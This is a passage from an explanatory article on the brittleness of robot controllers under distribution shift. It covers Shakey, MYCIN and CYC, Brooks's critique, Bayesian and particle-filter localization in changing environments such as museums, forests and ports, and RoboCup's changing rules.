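# Why robot controllers fail when the environment or the rules change

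## What a controller takes for granted, and the first complaints of brittleness

A robot is brittle if it works well under the conditions it was built for but much worse after a change that leaves the task just as feasible. The change can be as small as a different lamp, a moved sofa, a worn tyre or an amended rule. Researchers began using the word in the 1980s for programs that gave medical advice, but robots had shown the same weakness before then. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, count working reliably outside the training conditions among the field's main unsolved challenges.

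### From sensing to action

A controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A learned controller is usually called a policy. A controller runs in a loop. Sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image or the angle of a wheel. From this observation and earlier ones, the program forms a state estimate, which describes where the robot and the things around it probably are. The program then picks an action, the motors carry it out, the world changes a little, and the sensors deliver the next observation.

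Mehta and colleagues write $x_t$ for the true state of the world at time $t$, which a robot can rarely observe in full, $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action. The history $h_t$ is everything the robot has sensed and done so far. A state estimate in its fullest form is a probability distribution over true states given that history, $p(x_t \mid h_t)$. Robot builders learned to compute this distribution with Bayes's rule in the 1990s. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, c)$ gives the probability of each action, given the history and a context $c$ such as a written instruction. Many learned policies have no separate state estimate. A neural network maps images to motions, and whatever serves as an estimate is somewhere among the network's internal numbers.

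Assumptions about the world enter this loop through a hand-written model, a map or the training data. An engineer who writes that one turn of a wheel with a 10-centimetre radius moves the robot 63 centimetres has assumed that the wheel grips, which it may not do on wet tile. A prior map is made before the robot sets out, and the program treats it as true, so it will still show a door as open after someone has locked it. Engineers can at least read through a model or a map to find a false assumption, but training data carry assumptions that nobody wrote down. The training distribution is the range of situations, and their frequencies, in the data a controller learned from. If every recording comes from daytime, the data contain no examples of how the policy should behave at night, and its makers may not discover the problem until the robot's first evening.

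Learned policies come mostly from two procedures. In reinforcement learning the policy tries actions, often in a simulator, and collects a numerical reward; the training algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t, a_t, c)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning people record demonstrations, and the algorithm raises the probability that the policy assigns to the action the person took in each recorded situation. Both objectives are averages over the situations that came up. A situation that never came up adds nothing to either average, so nothing in the training settles what the policy will do there.

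This is also how shortcuts arise. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't necessarily connected to the task. Suppose people record a thousand demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a mug, and in all of them the mug stands just to the left of a red mat. Reaching to the left of the mat fits the recordings exactly as well as reaching for the mug, so the training objective doesn't favor either. A controller that learns to reach to the left of the mat will pass every test with this setup, but it will miss the mug if somebody moves the mat.

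### Measuring the gap

To compare a controller's performance before and after a change, researchers use a framework called a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a problem of repeated choice. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The contextual version adds a variable $c$, the context, that fixes the conditions of a run. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context can determine how states produce observations, how actions change the state, where a run begins, and what earns a reward. The robot usually can't observe $c$ directly, so it has to infer it or act without it.

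Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Let $D_{\text{design}}$ be the distribution of contexts for which the makers built the controller and $D_{\text{use}}$ the distribution it meets at work. The performance gap is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_{\text{design}}}[J(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_{\text{use}}}[J(\pi, c)].$$

Distribution shift is any difference between $D_{\text{design}}$ and $D_{\text{use}}$, and a situation is out-of-distribution if the training data did not cover it. Experimenters test the effect of a shift by training a policy in one set of contexts and evaluating it in another, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training or tuning in the new contexts.

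A policy may do worse on test tasks than on training tasks even when both come from the same distribution, as in the setting of *Explore-Go* (2024), because it trained on only a small number of tasks. Training on more tasks would help in that case, but it helps much less when the new conditions lie outside anything the designers thought to sample.

The formula also mixes brittleness with plain difficulty. Snow is harder than dry pavement for any wheeled machine. If $J^*(c)$ is the best performance that any controller could reach in context $c$ with the same body and sensors, the part of the gap that one can blame on the controller is

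$$B(\pi) = G(\pi) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{design}}}[J^*(c)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{use}}}[J^*(c)]\big).$$

An imaginary delivery robot completes 95 of 100 trips on dry pavement and 60 of 100 in snow. If the best possible controller would complete 97 and 85, the snow accounts for 12 of the 35 additional failures and the controller for 23. Nobody knows $J^*$ in practice. A skilled person steering the same robot through the same cameras is a rough stand-in, but comparisons that give the person better vision or dexterity than the robot has overstate $B$. If the change affects the reward, totals before and after are in different units, so success rates are the safer measure.

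### Four kinds of change

A household vacuum robot with a camera can meet all four kinds of change in a week. Glare from the low evening sun changes what the robot senses, though the room is the same. A thick new rug changes the physics, because the wheels slip and each turn moves the robot less far. A sofa placed across a doorway changes the layout. When the parents of a new baby want the robot kept out of the nursery during naps, the task or its rules change, while the objects and surfaces stay as they were.

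A robot could find out about these changes in different ways. It can detect a misplaced sofa by comparing its sensor readings with its map. It can detect slip on a rug only after its wheels have turned, because a still picture of a rug does not show its friction. No sensor will detect a new rule about naps, so somebody has to tell the robot, and the controller needs an input for receiving the rule.

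Real changes often combine several kinds. *Explore-Go* points out that moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot may alter the physics, the images or both. Mehta and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to grasp mugs and must then grasp a bottle or a bowl. The instruction hardly changes, but the image, the places where a gripper can hold the object and the force it needs all do.

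A controller can survive a change in two ways. A robust controller has one fixed behaviour that works across a range of conditions, like a delivery cart that takes every corner at walking pace, wet or dry. An adaptive controller behaves differently according to what it has met: the cart measures how far it rolls after braking and slows down when the distance grows. Robustness has a price that one can write down. Over any distribution of contexts,

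$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_c[J(\pi, c)] \le \mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, c)\big],$$

which is to say that the best single behaviour can at most equal, on average, a set of behaviours each chosen for its own conditions. The cart that always crawls is late on dry days. An adaptive controller can recover part of the difference, less whatever it spends on finding out which conditions it is in, and it can also find out wrongly.

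The distinction is about behaviour, so a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training is still adaptive if its actions depend on the history of the run. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work by Benjamins and colleagues that compared the two approaches in learning agents. Some agents received the context as part of their observation and could act on it. Others trained across the range of contexts without that information, much as in domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics or appearance during training.

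### Shakey's prepared rooms

From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on Shakey, an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. A large computer steered it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports. The goal in the earliest reports was a machine able to "function independently in realistic environments." The team then built surroundings that a later report described as "real, but contrived."

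The robot's surroundings were highly contrived. It could move only on nearly flat floors, and the objects in its rooms were purpose-made blocks and wedges, with each surface painted a uniform red, grey or white. The team had first used black paint for contrast but replaced it with red because the range finder needed some reflected light. Evenly spaced fluorescent tubes and pale walls almost eliminated shadows and, in the computer room, kept the brightest spot no more than two and a half times as bright as the dimmest. The team chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect, and ran a dark moulding along the foot of the walls. Peter Hart, one of the builders, says in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that the moulding was visible even to a poor camera and let the program correct the position error that built up as it counted the steps of the robot's motors.

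Inside these rooms the software was flexible. It modeled the world as statements in formal logic, such as that a certain door was open or a box was in a certain room. A planning program called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the model's current state into the goal. Another program, PLANEX, monitored execution. When a step went wrong, it planned again from that point and reused what it could of the old plan. A person could type in a new goal without reprogramming Shakey, as long as the model had terms for it. The robot could therefore cope with some changes of task and with accidents during execution. The paint, the lamps and the level floor had shielded it from changes in what it sensed and in the physics. It was also slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that it could form and execute such plans over some hours "on a very good day."

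The experimenters tested one change of layout. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, mentions a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not notice the move as it happened, but might detect the difference later if the block mattered to its current step. The Stanford CART, a second robot in the same account, failed when only the angle of the sun changed, because the program that estimated its position mistook the moving shadows for fixed features of the scene.

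Brooks concludes that Shakey worked only because its rooms were carefully engineered, and adds that twenty years later no mobile robot had matched all of its performance in an ordinary office. He bases the conclusion on how the rooms were prepared, and does not compare success rates in SRI's rooms and in an office. The SRI team was open about the limitation, and in its report in Nilsson called its first step towards general vision "very small indeed."

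### McCarthy and Lenat: missing common sense

John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, defined "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). He applied the word to expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to recognise their own limits. The second failing worried him most. A robot that stops and calls for help when the floor turns icy has a performance gap, but it has recognised its limits.

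McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked questions, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but it had no concept of death and no real representation of the patient. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before then. MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium missing from its lists, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. That reply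 is useless but safe, whereas the cholera recommendation has the same form as a good answer, and only a physician with common sense would catch the mistake.

McCarthy thought MYCIN lacked everyday knowledge about how situations change. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, he observed that the program gave no prognosis and could not answer what would happen if the patient took penicillin. The cholera case was even harder, because the drug kills bacteria while the patient is losing fluid. A "robot physician" would also need common sense physics, such as the knowledge that a dropped glass of water will break and that the water will not splash ten feet. It would have to draw conclusions from a patient's appearance too, and in the lecture's last part, *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy judged computer vision unready for that.

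McCarthy granted that chess programs and other narrow systems do well without common sense. By this reasoning, a robot might also do well in a closed and stable setting, but it should fail outside that setting, often without any sign that it is failing. McCarthy also doubted that tuning would fix this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned the best values for its numerical parameters, yet no setting of them could produce some of the desired behaviour. Today's learned policies also consist of numerical parameters, but vastly more of them. It is now an experimental question whether some setting produces the right behaviour, and whether training on the available data will find it.

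Doug Lenat adopted McCarthy's diagnosis and proposed to supply the missing knowledge by hand. At the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, announced a ten-year project to build a store of general knowledge. They argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on increasingly general knowledge when their expertise runs out, and by drawing analogies with distant fields. The team would encode about 400 varied articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything the articles' writers had assumed readers already knew. A larger staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. At a paragraph per person per day, they estimated the work would take about 150 person-years.

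One example shows how the store would reduce brittleness. An expert gives a medical program the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. The rule fails when a patient lies. In an ordinary expert system, someone has to notice the error and add an exception. In CYC, the term for asking a question in an interview would connect to general entries on communicating and remembering, each with its own conditions for success. The program could negate those conditions to generate exceptions that no one had entered, such as the patient misunderstanding the question, misremembering the answer, or not wanting to tell the truth.

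Applied to robots, the proposal implies that a machine with broader general knowledge of the world should perform better after a change, even without data on that particular change. This knowledge should help most when the task or its rules change, since those changes call for reasoning. The proposal implies almost nothing about glare and shadows, because Lenat and colleagues left perceptual knowledge, such as visual scenes, out of the plan for the decade. Lenat (1995) later wrote that the founders had known they had little chance of success but had seen no alternative to trying. A later paper from the project, *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, still attributed the brittleness of expert systems mainly to a lack of common sense.

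### Brooks: do without the detailed model

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that more knowledge of this sort would make no difference. He called Lenat's project wholly disembodied and expected that each layer of facts would need another beneath it until the system had some form of body. He blamed the sequence that Shakey had made standard, in which a robot senses, builds a model, plans in the model and then acts. Most of the computing time went into perception and model-building, yet no vision program could produce an accurate model of a realistic scene, and errors in the model carried over into the plan. Brooks proposed to connect sensing to action through many short paths, each directly producing some piece of behaviour, and to have the robot check the world by sensing it again.

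The paper's best evidence is a vehicle that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored in the early 1980s to follow a paved road in daylight by camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it. Even with strong assumptions about what roads look like, they produced results that Brooks calls "ludicrously wrong." Under pressure to give demonstrations, teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University dropped the model. Their programs picked out the road in the image and successfully steered the vehicles along it. Road following is a favourable case, however, because nearly everything needed for steering is in view. It is hard to fetch a parcel from a room two floors up without some record of unseen places.

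Critics often thought Brooks wanted no internal representation at all, a complaint he acknowledges in a passage quoted in the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*. The 1991 paper claims only that complete models of the surroundings are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. Brooks said bluntly that mixed designs, which put a symbolic planner on top of a reactive layer, improved performance a little and extended the planner's limits somewhat.

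That leads to testable predictions. Robots that depend on a detailed map should fail as the world changes and no longer matches it, robots with short paths from sensing to action should keep working, and hybrids should reach the planner's old limits a little later. The weakness in this reasoning is that the short paths rely on assumptions too. A program that steers by the part of the image it labels "road" needs a rule for applying that label, and somebody wrote the rule, or fitted it to pictures, under particular light and on particular asphalt. Fresh snow can make the rule fail even if the program uses no map.

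## Finding one's place with probabilities and a fixed map, from the 1990s

Brooks objected to detailed models partly because mistakes in perception carried over into the plan. In the 1990s other roboticists found a way to keep the map and tolerate the mistakes. Their programs gave every possible position of the robot a probability and revised the probabilities after each movement and each sensor reading. This method copes very well with noisy sensors and slipping wheels, but badly with a building that has changed.

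### Predict, then correct

As before, $x_t$ is the state and $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, but the state now consists only of the robot's position and heading. The movement that the wheels recorded between $t-1$ and $t$ is $a_{t-1}$, and the map is $m$. Roboticists call the estimate of this state the robot's belief, $\mathrm{bel}(x_t)$. A program called a Bayes filter keeps the belief up to date. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1999) derives the filter's two steps from the rules of probability.

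The prediction step deals with movement. The robot could have reached $x_t$ from many earlier positions, so the program adds up all the possibilities:

$$\overline{\mathrm{bel}}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\mathrm{bel}(x_{t-1})\,dx_{t-1}.$$

The first factor under the integral, the motion model, is the probability that the robot ends at $x_t$ after starting at $x_{t-1}$ and recording the movement $a_{t-1}$. Because wheels slip, this probability spreads over a small region, and the robot's position usually becomes less certain as it drives.

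The correction step deals with sensing. Bayes's rule multiplies the predicted probability of each position by the probability of getting the actual reading there:

$$\mathrm{bel}(x_t) = \eta\, p(o_t \mid x_t, m)\,\overline{\mathrm{bel}}(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The factor $p(o_t \mid x_t, m)$ is the sensor model. For a range finder, the program follows the beam across the map from $x_t$ to the nearest obstacle and compares that distance with the measured one.

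Suppose someone switches a robot on in a corridor with several identical doors. Every position starts out equally probable. The robot detects a door, and the probability rises to a peak at each door on the map. The robot rolls forward a metre, and the peaks move with it and widen a little. If it then detects a door again, only a peak that has landed on another door remains, and the robot has found its place.

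Strictly, both factors should depend on the robot's whole history. Fox and colleagues drop the history by assuming that the robot's position is the only thing that changes and affects the readings. They call this the Markov assumption, or the static-world assumption. It implies that the map is correct, that nothing missing from the map moves, and that readings are independent of one another once the position is known. Penedo, Pavão and colleagues used the filter for simulated soccer players in *Markov Localization in the RoboCup Simulation League*. They assume independence for a practical reason, since the computation would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of readings and movements.

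### A few thousand guesses

The equations cover infinitely many positions, but a computer can handle only a finite number, so Fox and colleagues divided the floor into a grid. With cells of 15 centimetres and headings 2 degrees apart, an area of 30 by 30 metres has 7.2 million cells. Computers of the day could not update that many at every reading, so the team updated only the cells whose probability was not negligible, generally fewer than 5% of the total once the robot had found its position.

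A particle filter replaces the grid with a set of particles, each a guess at the robot's complete position and heading. The program moves every particle by the recorded movement plus a random error drawn from the motion model. It then weights each particle in proportion to $p(o_t \mid x_t, m)$, the probability of the new reading at that position and heading. Finally, it draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, so likely guesses tend to be copied and unlikely ones dropped. The belief is high where the particles are close together. Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, found that 1,000 to 5,000 particles worked best on their robot. With fewer, the approximation was poor, and with more, the computer fell behind and missed readings.

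Oddly, the approximation can become less accurate when the sensor is very precise. In a simulated task with 1,000 particles and very little sensor noise (1%), the average error was 238 centimetres, more than with a moderately noisy sensor. When the sensor is precise, only particles very close to the robot's true position get a high weight, and if there are none, the program deletes all the particles in the surrounding area. Engineers can avoid this by making the program assume the sensor is noisier than it is, but Thrun and colleagues object that this discards information the robot has already collected.

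### The boarded-up door

In a simple example of a wrong map, a robot is at A or B, with equal prior odds. The map shows a door at A and none at B. The robot is at A, but somebody has boarded up the door. The robot's sensor reports "no door" with probability 0.9 where there is no door and 0.1 where there is one.

The robot takes three readings, and all are "no door", as expected in front of boards. According to the map, three such readings have probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$ at A and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ at B. The odds are 729 to 1 in favour of B, the wrong place, and the robot's belief in A is 0.14%.

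Now let the program allow a 5% chance, at each spot, that the map is wrong about the door. The probability of the three readings at A becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.729 = 0.0374,$$

and at B it becomes $0.95 \times 0.729 + 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.6926$. The belief in A is now $0.0374 / 0.73$, or about 5%.

The robot still gives the wrong place, B, the higher probability, but further readings can now correct the error. Suppose it takes two more readings of an undisturbed feature, each nine times as probable at A as at B. Together they favour A by 81 to 1, which is enough to overturn odds of 18.5 to 1 for B. Odds of 729 to 1 would still leave B ahead by 9 to 1.

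The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but the simpler model produces false confidence because it leaves out the possibility that doors get boarded up. The program also counted the three readings as separate pieces of evidence, although the boards caused all three. *A Probabilistic Approach to Collaborative Multi-Robot Localization* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 2000) describes a similar problem with robots that corrected their positions by sighting one another. Repeated sightings used the same evidence twice and could make the robots overconfident. The program therefore ignored a second sighting of the same robot until the observer had travelled 2.5 metres, which also meant discarding any new information in that sighting.

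Fully accounting for uncertainty in the map also takes a lot of computation. If two spots may or may not have a door, there are four possible maps. With a hundred such spots there are $2^{100}$, too many for a program to go through one by one.

### Crowds in two museums

In the late 1990s, two tour-guide robots worked among museum visitors, whose movements constantly violated the assumption that the world is static. Rhino guided visitors through the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days and covered more than 18 kilometres. Minerva spent 13 days in the National Museum of American History in Washington and covered 44 kilometres. Both compared laser range readings with a map of fixed obstacles. Visitors stood around them in groups, so many beams hit a person instead of a wall. A person a metre away gives much the same reading as a wall a metre away, so the robots' position estimates drifted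 towards places close to walls. This was dangerous because the robots relied on knowing their position on the map to avoid glass cases, metal bars and staircases, which their sensors could not detect.

Fox and colleagues had already built some tolerance into the sensor model by mixing two distributions. One is a bell curve around the distance that the map predicts, and the other covers the chance that the beam hits something unmapped on the way. They fitted the mixture to eleven million pairs of predicted and measured distances. The model coped with the occasional passer-by, but not when more than half of the readings were wrong, because it represents interference only on average.

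The boarded-up door shows the limits of averaging. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the map, the odds for B after three readings are 232 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, but they still reach about 77 million to 1 after ten. If there is instead a single 5% chance that the map itself is wrong, the odds stay below 19 to 1 however many readings the robot takes. A mixed model also makes the robot take more readings when nobody is in the way, because each reading that agrees with the map counts for less.

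The team then added filters that discarded suspicious readings before the correction step. Rhino's entropy filter dropped every reading that would have made the belief less certain. Because people make range readings shorter, never longer, Minerva's distance filter dropped any reading that was, with a probability above 99%, shorter than the map predicted.

The researchers compared the programs by replaying Rhino's logs from a closed museum and from 4.8 hours of peak traffic, when visitors corrupted more than half of the readings for long stretches. They counted the position as lost when the estimate was more than 45 centimetres off for at least 20 seconds. In the crowd, the position was lost 26.8% of the time without a filter, 1.1% with the entropy filter and 1.2% with the distance filter. The reference path was an average over runs of the same programs, which the team checked by eye, so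 the comparison shows large failures more reliably than small errors.

The distance filter has its own limitations. It works only for range finders. If workmen remove a partition, the readings become longer than the map predicts, and the filter keeps them all. The filter also requires the robot's position to be roughly known already, because it averages the probability that a reading is shorter than predicted over the current belief about position. If boards cover an open doorway, the reading is shorter than predicted only if the robot is at A. Starting from even odds, the filter would keep this reading, and would discard it only if the belief in A were already about 98%.

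The distance filter allowed the map to be simpler. Fox and colleagues gave the program a ground plan of their department that showed the walls but not the doors, desks or chairs, and the filter ignored the furniture. A simpler map has fewer details that can be wrong, but also fewer features for telling rooms apart.

### The kidnapped robot

In the kidnapped-robot problem, someone picks up a robot that has correctly estimated its position and carries it elsewhere without any signal to the robot that it has been moved. Roboticists use this problem to test whether a program can recover when it assigns a high probability to the wrong place, which is harder than starting with no estimate at all.

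Fox and colleagues simulated kidnappings by altering the museum logs. At random moments, they turned the robot by about half a circle and shifted it by up to a metre, without recording either movement in the wheel data.

| Replayed museum logs | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position lost, closed museum | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Position lost, crowded museum | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
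| Average recovery time after a kidnapping, closed museum | 237 s | 1,779 s | 188 s |
| Position lost with kidnappings, crowded museum | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |

The entropy filter did as well as the distance filter in ordinary crowds, but far worse than no filter after a kidnapping. It accepts only readings that confirm the robot's current belief about its position, so it discards those that would show that belief is wrong. The distance filter avoids this problem because a misplaced robot also gets readings longer than the map predicts, and the filter keeps those as evidence against the wrong position.

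After a kidnapping, a plain particle filter may never recover, because drawing new particles from old ones only copies positions already in the set, and none of these may be near the robot. A simple repair is to scatter a few random particles over the map at every step. In their work on robot teams, Fox and colleagues interpret this as a motion model in which the robot very occasionally jumps to an arbitrary place. The random particles use up computing time even when nothing is wrong. Thrun and colleagues add that the result no longer approaches the correct probabilities, however many particles one uses.

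A later refinement injects random particles only when the readings become improbable. The program keeps two running averages of the particles' weights before rescaling, a fast one $w_{\text{fast}}$ and a slow one $w_{\text{slow}}$, and replaces a fraction

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

of the set. As long as the map predicts the readings as well as usual, the fraction stays near zero. Budden and Prokopenko, in *Improved Particle Filtering for Pseudo-Uniform Belief Distributions in Robot Localisation*, use a relative of this for simulated soccer players, replacing particles that contradict the latest sightings with new ones that agree with them.

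The trigger can fire needlessly or fail to fire when it should. A sudden crowd makes the readings improbable, so the program scatters particles even though nobody has moved the robot. The trigger depends on the readings fitting badly wherever the particles are, so the boarded-up door may not set it off. The map predicts no door at B, and the readings therefore fit well there even though it is the wrong place.

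Thrun and colleagues proposed a more selective method called Mixture-MCL. It draws some of the particles from places where the latest reading would be likely, then weights them by how well they fit the previous belief and the recorded movement. They tested it on Minerva's laser logs with artificial kidnappings and measured the share of time in which the estimate was more than 2 metres off. Mixture-MCL cut that share by as much as 70% compared with the plain filter, and by 32% compared with the filter that had random particles. It also helped in a real incident, though this was a single run. Minerva had a camera that looked at the ceiling, and visitors covered it with their hands and put dirt on the lens. About ten minutes into one recording, the wheel data went wrong for unexplained reasons. The plain filter never found its place again, while Mixture-MCL and the filter with random particles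 both recovered quickly.

To use the method with range finders, the team first had to build tables linking typical readings to the positions they might come from. The tables depend on the map, so a change to the building makes both out of date.

### Maps that are months old

Some changes to a robot's surroundings, such as snowbanks or stacks of containers, may last for weeks. Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) measured how well current programs locate a robot despite such changes in *One year in a forest*. They drove a half-tonne robot along six routes in a subarctic forest in Quebec over twelve months and recorded 64 kilometres of data with lidar (a scanning laser range finder), radar and cameras. They then made maps from one day in June, one in October and one in January, and had five programs locate the robot in these maps using data from August, November and March. The robot always started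 within a metre of the map's starting point. The programs could not update their maps between runs, which made the test a deliberate worst case.

The two camera programs failed in every pairing of different days, even within the same season. One could not find its starting position, and the other lost track within the first 100 metres. The radar program failed at the start in almost every pairing that involved winter data. The lidar programs did much better. The best, 2Fast-2Lamaa, kept its error below 2% of the distance travelled in all but two pairings, both of which involved winter data. It also stopped early on the November recording, probably because of a software fault. Another lidar program, WILN, finished most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5% when it used March data with the June map.

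Boxan and colleagues think that snow in the new sensor data contributed more to the 44.5% than the age of the map did. WILN also had trouble in winter with a winter map, when it crashed and left 32% of the distance unfinished. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of an old map from those of a difficult season, because the two tend to occur together.

A test on the moving robot in March 2025 gives a clearer case of an outdated map. The robot tried to repeat a route it had recorded 113 days earlier, but lidar localization failed on a ploughed stretch where the snowbanks had grown to as much as 3 metres. The team got it working again by discarding every lidar return from less than 2.6 metres above the ground, which left tall objects and treetops. Like the distance filter in the museum, this keeps the part of the world that the map still describes correctly. The method needs a sensor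 that can see that high, and the researchers doubt that it would work with a lidar that has a narrower vertical view.

Radar scans in a single plane, and the program also assumes that the robot tilts at each point as it did when it made the map. When the robot climbed a snowbank, the plane tilted with it and the radar beam hit the ground on one side.

The same year of data gives some support to Brooks's prediction that robots without detailed maps would keep going as the world changed. A program that used only wheel rotation and inertial sensors had a median error in distance travelled of less than 0.9% in summer and 1.8% in autumn and winter. These sensors do not observe the surroundings, so the changed appearance of a snow-covered scene does not affect them. But this measure ignores heading errors, and without outside references the program cannot correct the drift that builds up over a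 long trip.

*DuLoc* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed map with recent observations. The system steers 32 vehicles in a container port of about a million square metres, where cargo and machinery move constantly and metal structures interfere with satellite positioning. It compares each lidar scan with a prior map, from which the team had removed moving objects, and with a local map built from the last few scans. The prior map stops long-term drift, and the local map supplies features where the port has changed. Over 2,856 hours of operation, the mean error was 8.3 centimetres and the system was available 99.98% of the time, which would leave about 34 minutes without a usable position. The programs tested for comparison failed within 30 minutes.

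These figures are much better than those from the forest, but a port's quays and buildings stay in place all year, and snow doesn't bury them. The system still needs a careful initial survey and has to match every scan twice. The local map also depends on the vehicle's estimates of its position, so any error in those estimates enters the map.

### Keeping the map up to date

A robot has to know where it is before it can correct an outdated map. If it is at B but places itself at A, where the map shows a door, it will find no door and delete one that exists. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, posted online in 2026 but first presented in 2019, compares several update rules for camera maps over three months. A map that never changes should work well at first and fail later. Replacing all the old features with those in the latest image keeps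 the map current, but if something blocks the camera and the robot misjudges its position, the new features go into the wrong places and break the map. Even tiny errors accumulate, because each new map inherits the errors of the previous one. If features are added but never deleted, the map grows until matching becomes slow and different places start to look alike.

Lookalike places were a serious problem in the forest, where one stretch of road resembles the next. When a mapping program recognizes a place it has visited before, it adjusts its estimate of the whole route so that the two visits coincide. One radar program, which used a fixed threshold for accepting a match, detected 9,860 revisits in 48 runs, and the vast majority were false. On average, its error was 44 percentage points higher than that of the same program without the recognition step.

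*SEAM* (Kim, 2026) works with lidar maps from a construction site where materials appeared and disappeared within ten days. Most earlier methods treat the robot's routes from previous visits as fixed. Small alignment errors then accumulate with every visit, so it is better to recalculate all the routes together whenever a new recording arrives. However, this shifts the old routes slightly, which leaves the program's evidence about which objects had moved in the wrong place. Kim divides each route into short segments and stores the evidence with its segment, so that the two shift together and the program doesn't have to recompute the evidence.

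Kim also addresses the mistake of counting related readings as independent ones. Mapping programs commonly keep a running score for each small cube of space, which goes up when a laser beam stops there and down when a beam passes through. Beams that graze a wall at a shallow angle often seem to pass through it, and enough of them will erase the wall from the map while it is still standing. SEAM therefore records the beams' directions and the number of separate viewpoints, and it gives little weight to many readings from one side. This requires storing more data for every cube, and a robot that has seen a wall from only one direction must drive round to another before SEAM gives its readings full weight.

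## Robot soccer and its yearly rule changes, 1997 to 2026

RoboCup is a yearly robotics tournament whose goal is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. At the first one, in 1997, three soccer competitions took up half a hotel ballroom, as Stone recalls in *What's Hot at RoboCup* (2016). The organisers change the rules every year to make the game harder and more like human soccer, so the tournament is a natural experiment on what happens to working controllers when their surroundings change. This is easiest to see in the Standard Platform League, where all teams use the same model of robot and differ only in their software. The league began with Sony's four-legged AIBO and in 2008 brought in the NAO, a humanoid about 60 centimetres tall.

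### A field made for colour cameras

Early fields were almost as carefully prepared as Shakey's rooms. The RoboCup Technical Committee's *Sony Four Legged Robot Football League Rule Book* (2004), written for the 2005 season, specified a green carpet with white lines, a yellow goal at one end and a sky-blue goal at the other. Four beacons stood beside the field, each with bands of white, pink and the colour of the nearer goal, in an order that made every beacon unique. Ceiling lamps supplied about 1,000 lux, roughly twice the light of an ordinary office.

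Stone explains that the colours were there to simplify vision. A program could use a table to assign each pixel to a colour class, then look for patches of colour, such as the orange of the ball. It could work out the robot's position and heading from the distances and directions of two beacons, and tell which way to play from the colour of a goal. This relied on steady light, because the same carpet gives different camera values under a different lamp. The league for small wheeled robots also needed consistent lighting. Under the F180 Technical Committee's *Laws of the F180 League 2006* (2006), organisers were to aim for uniform, diffuse light of about 500 lux or more, though from 2004 they had to manage without special lighting equipment.

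The league then took these aids away one by one. A low wall around the first fields kept the ball and the robots in. Under the 2005 rules the field had no wall, so a robot that misjudged its position could walk off it. When the ball rolled out, referees returned it to one of six fixed points. Bowdoin College's team noted that the 2007 rules cut the beacons from four to two and dropped pink altogether. This left vision programs with fewer colours to tell apart and localization programs with fewer landmarks.

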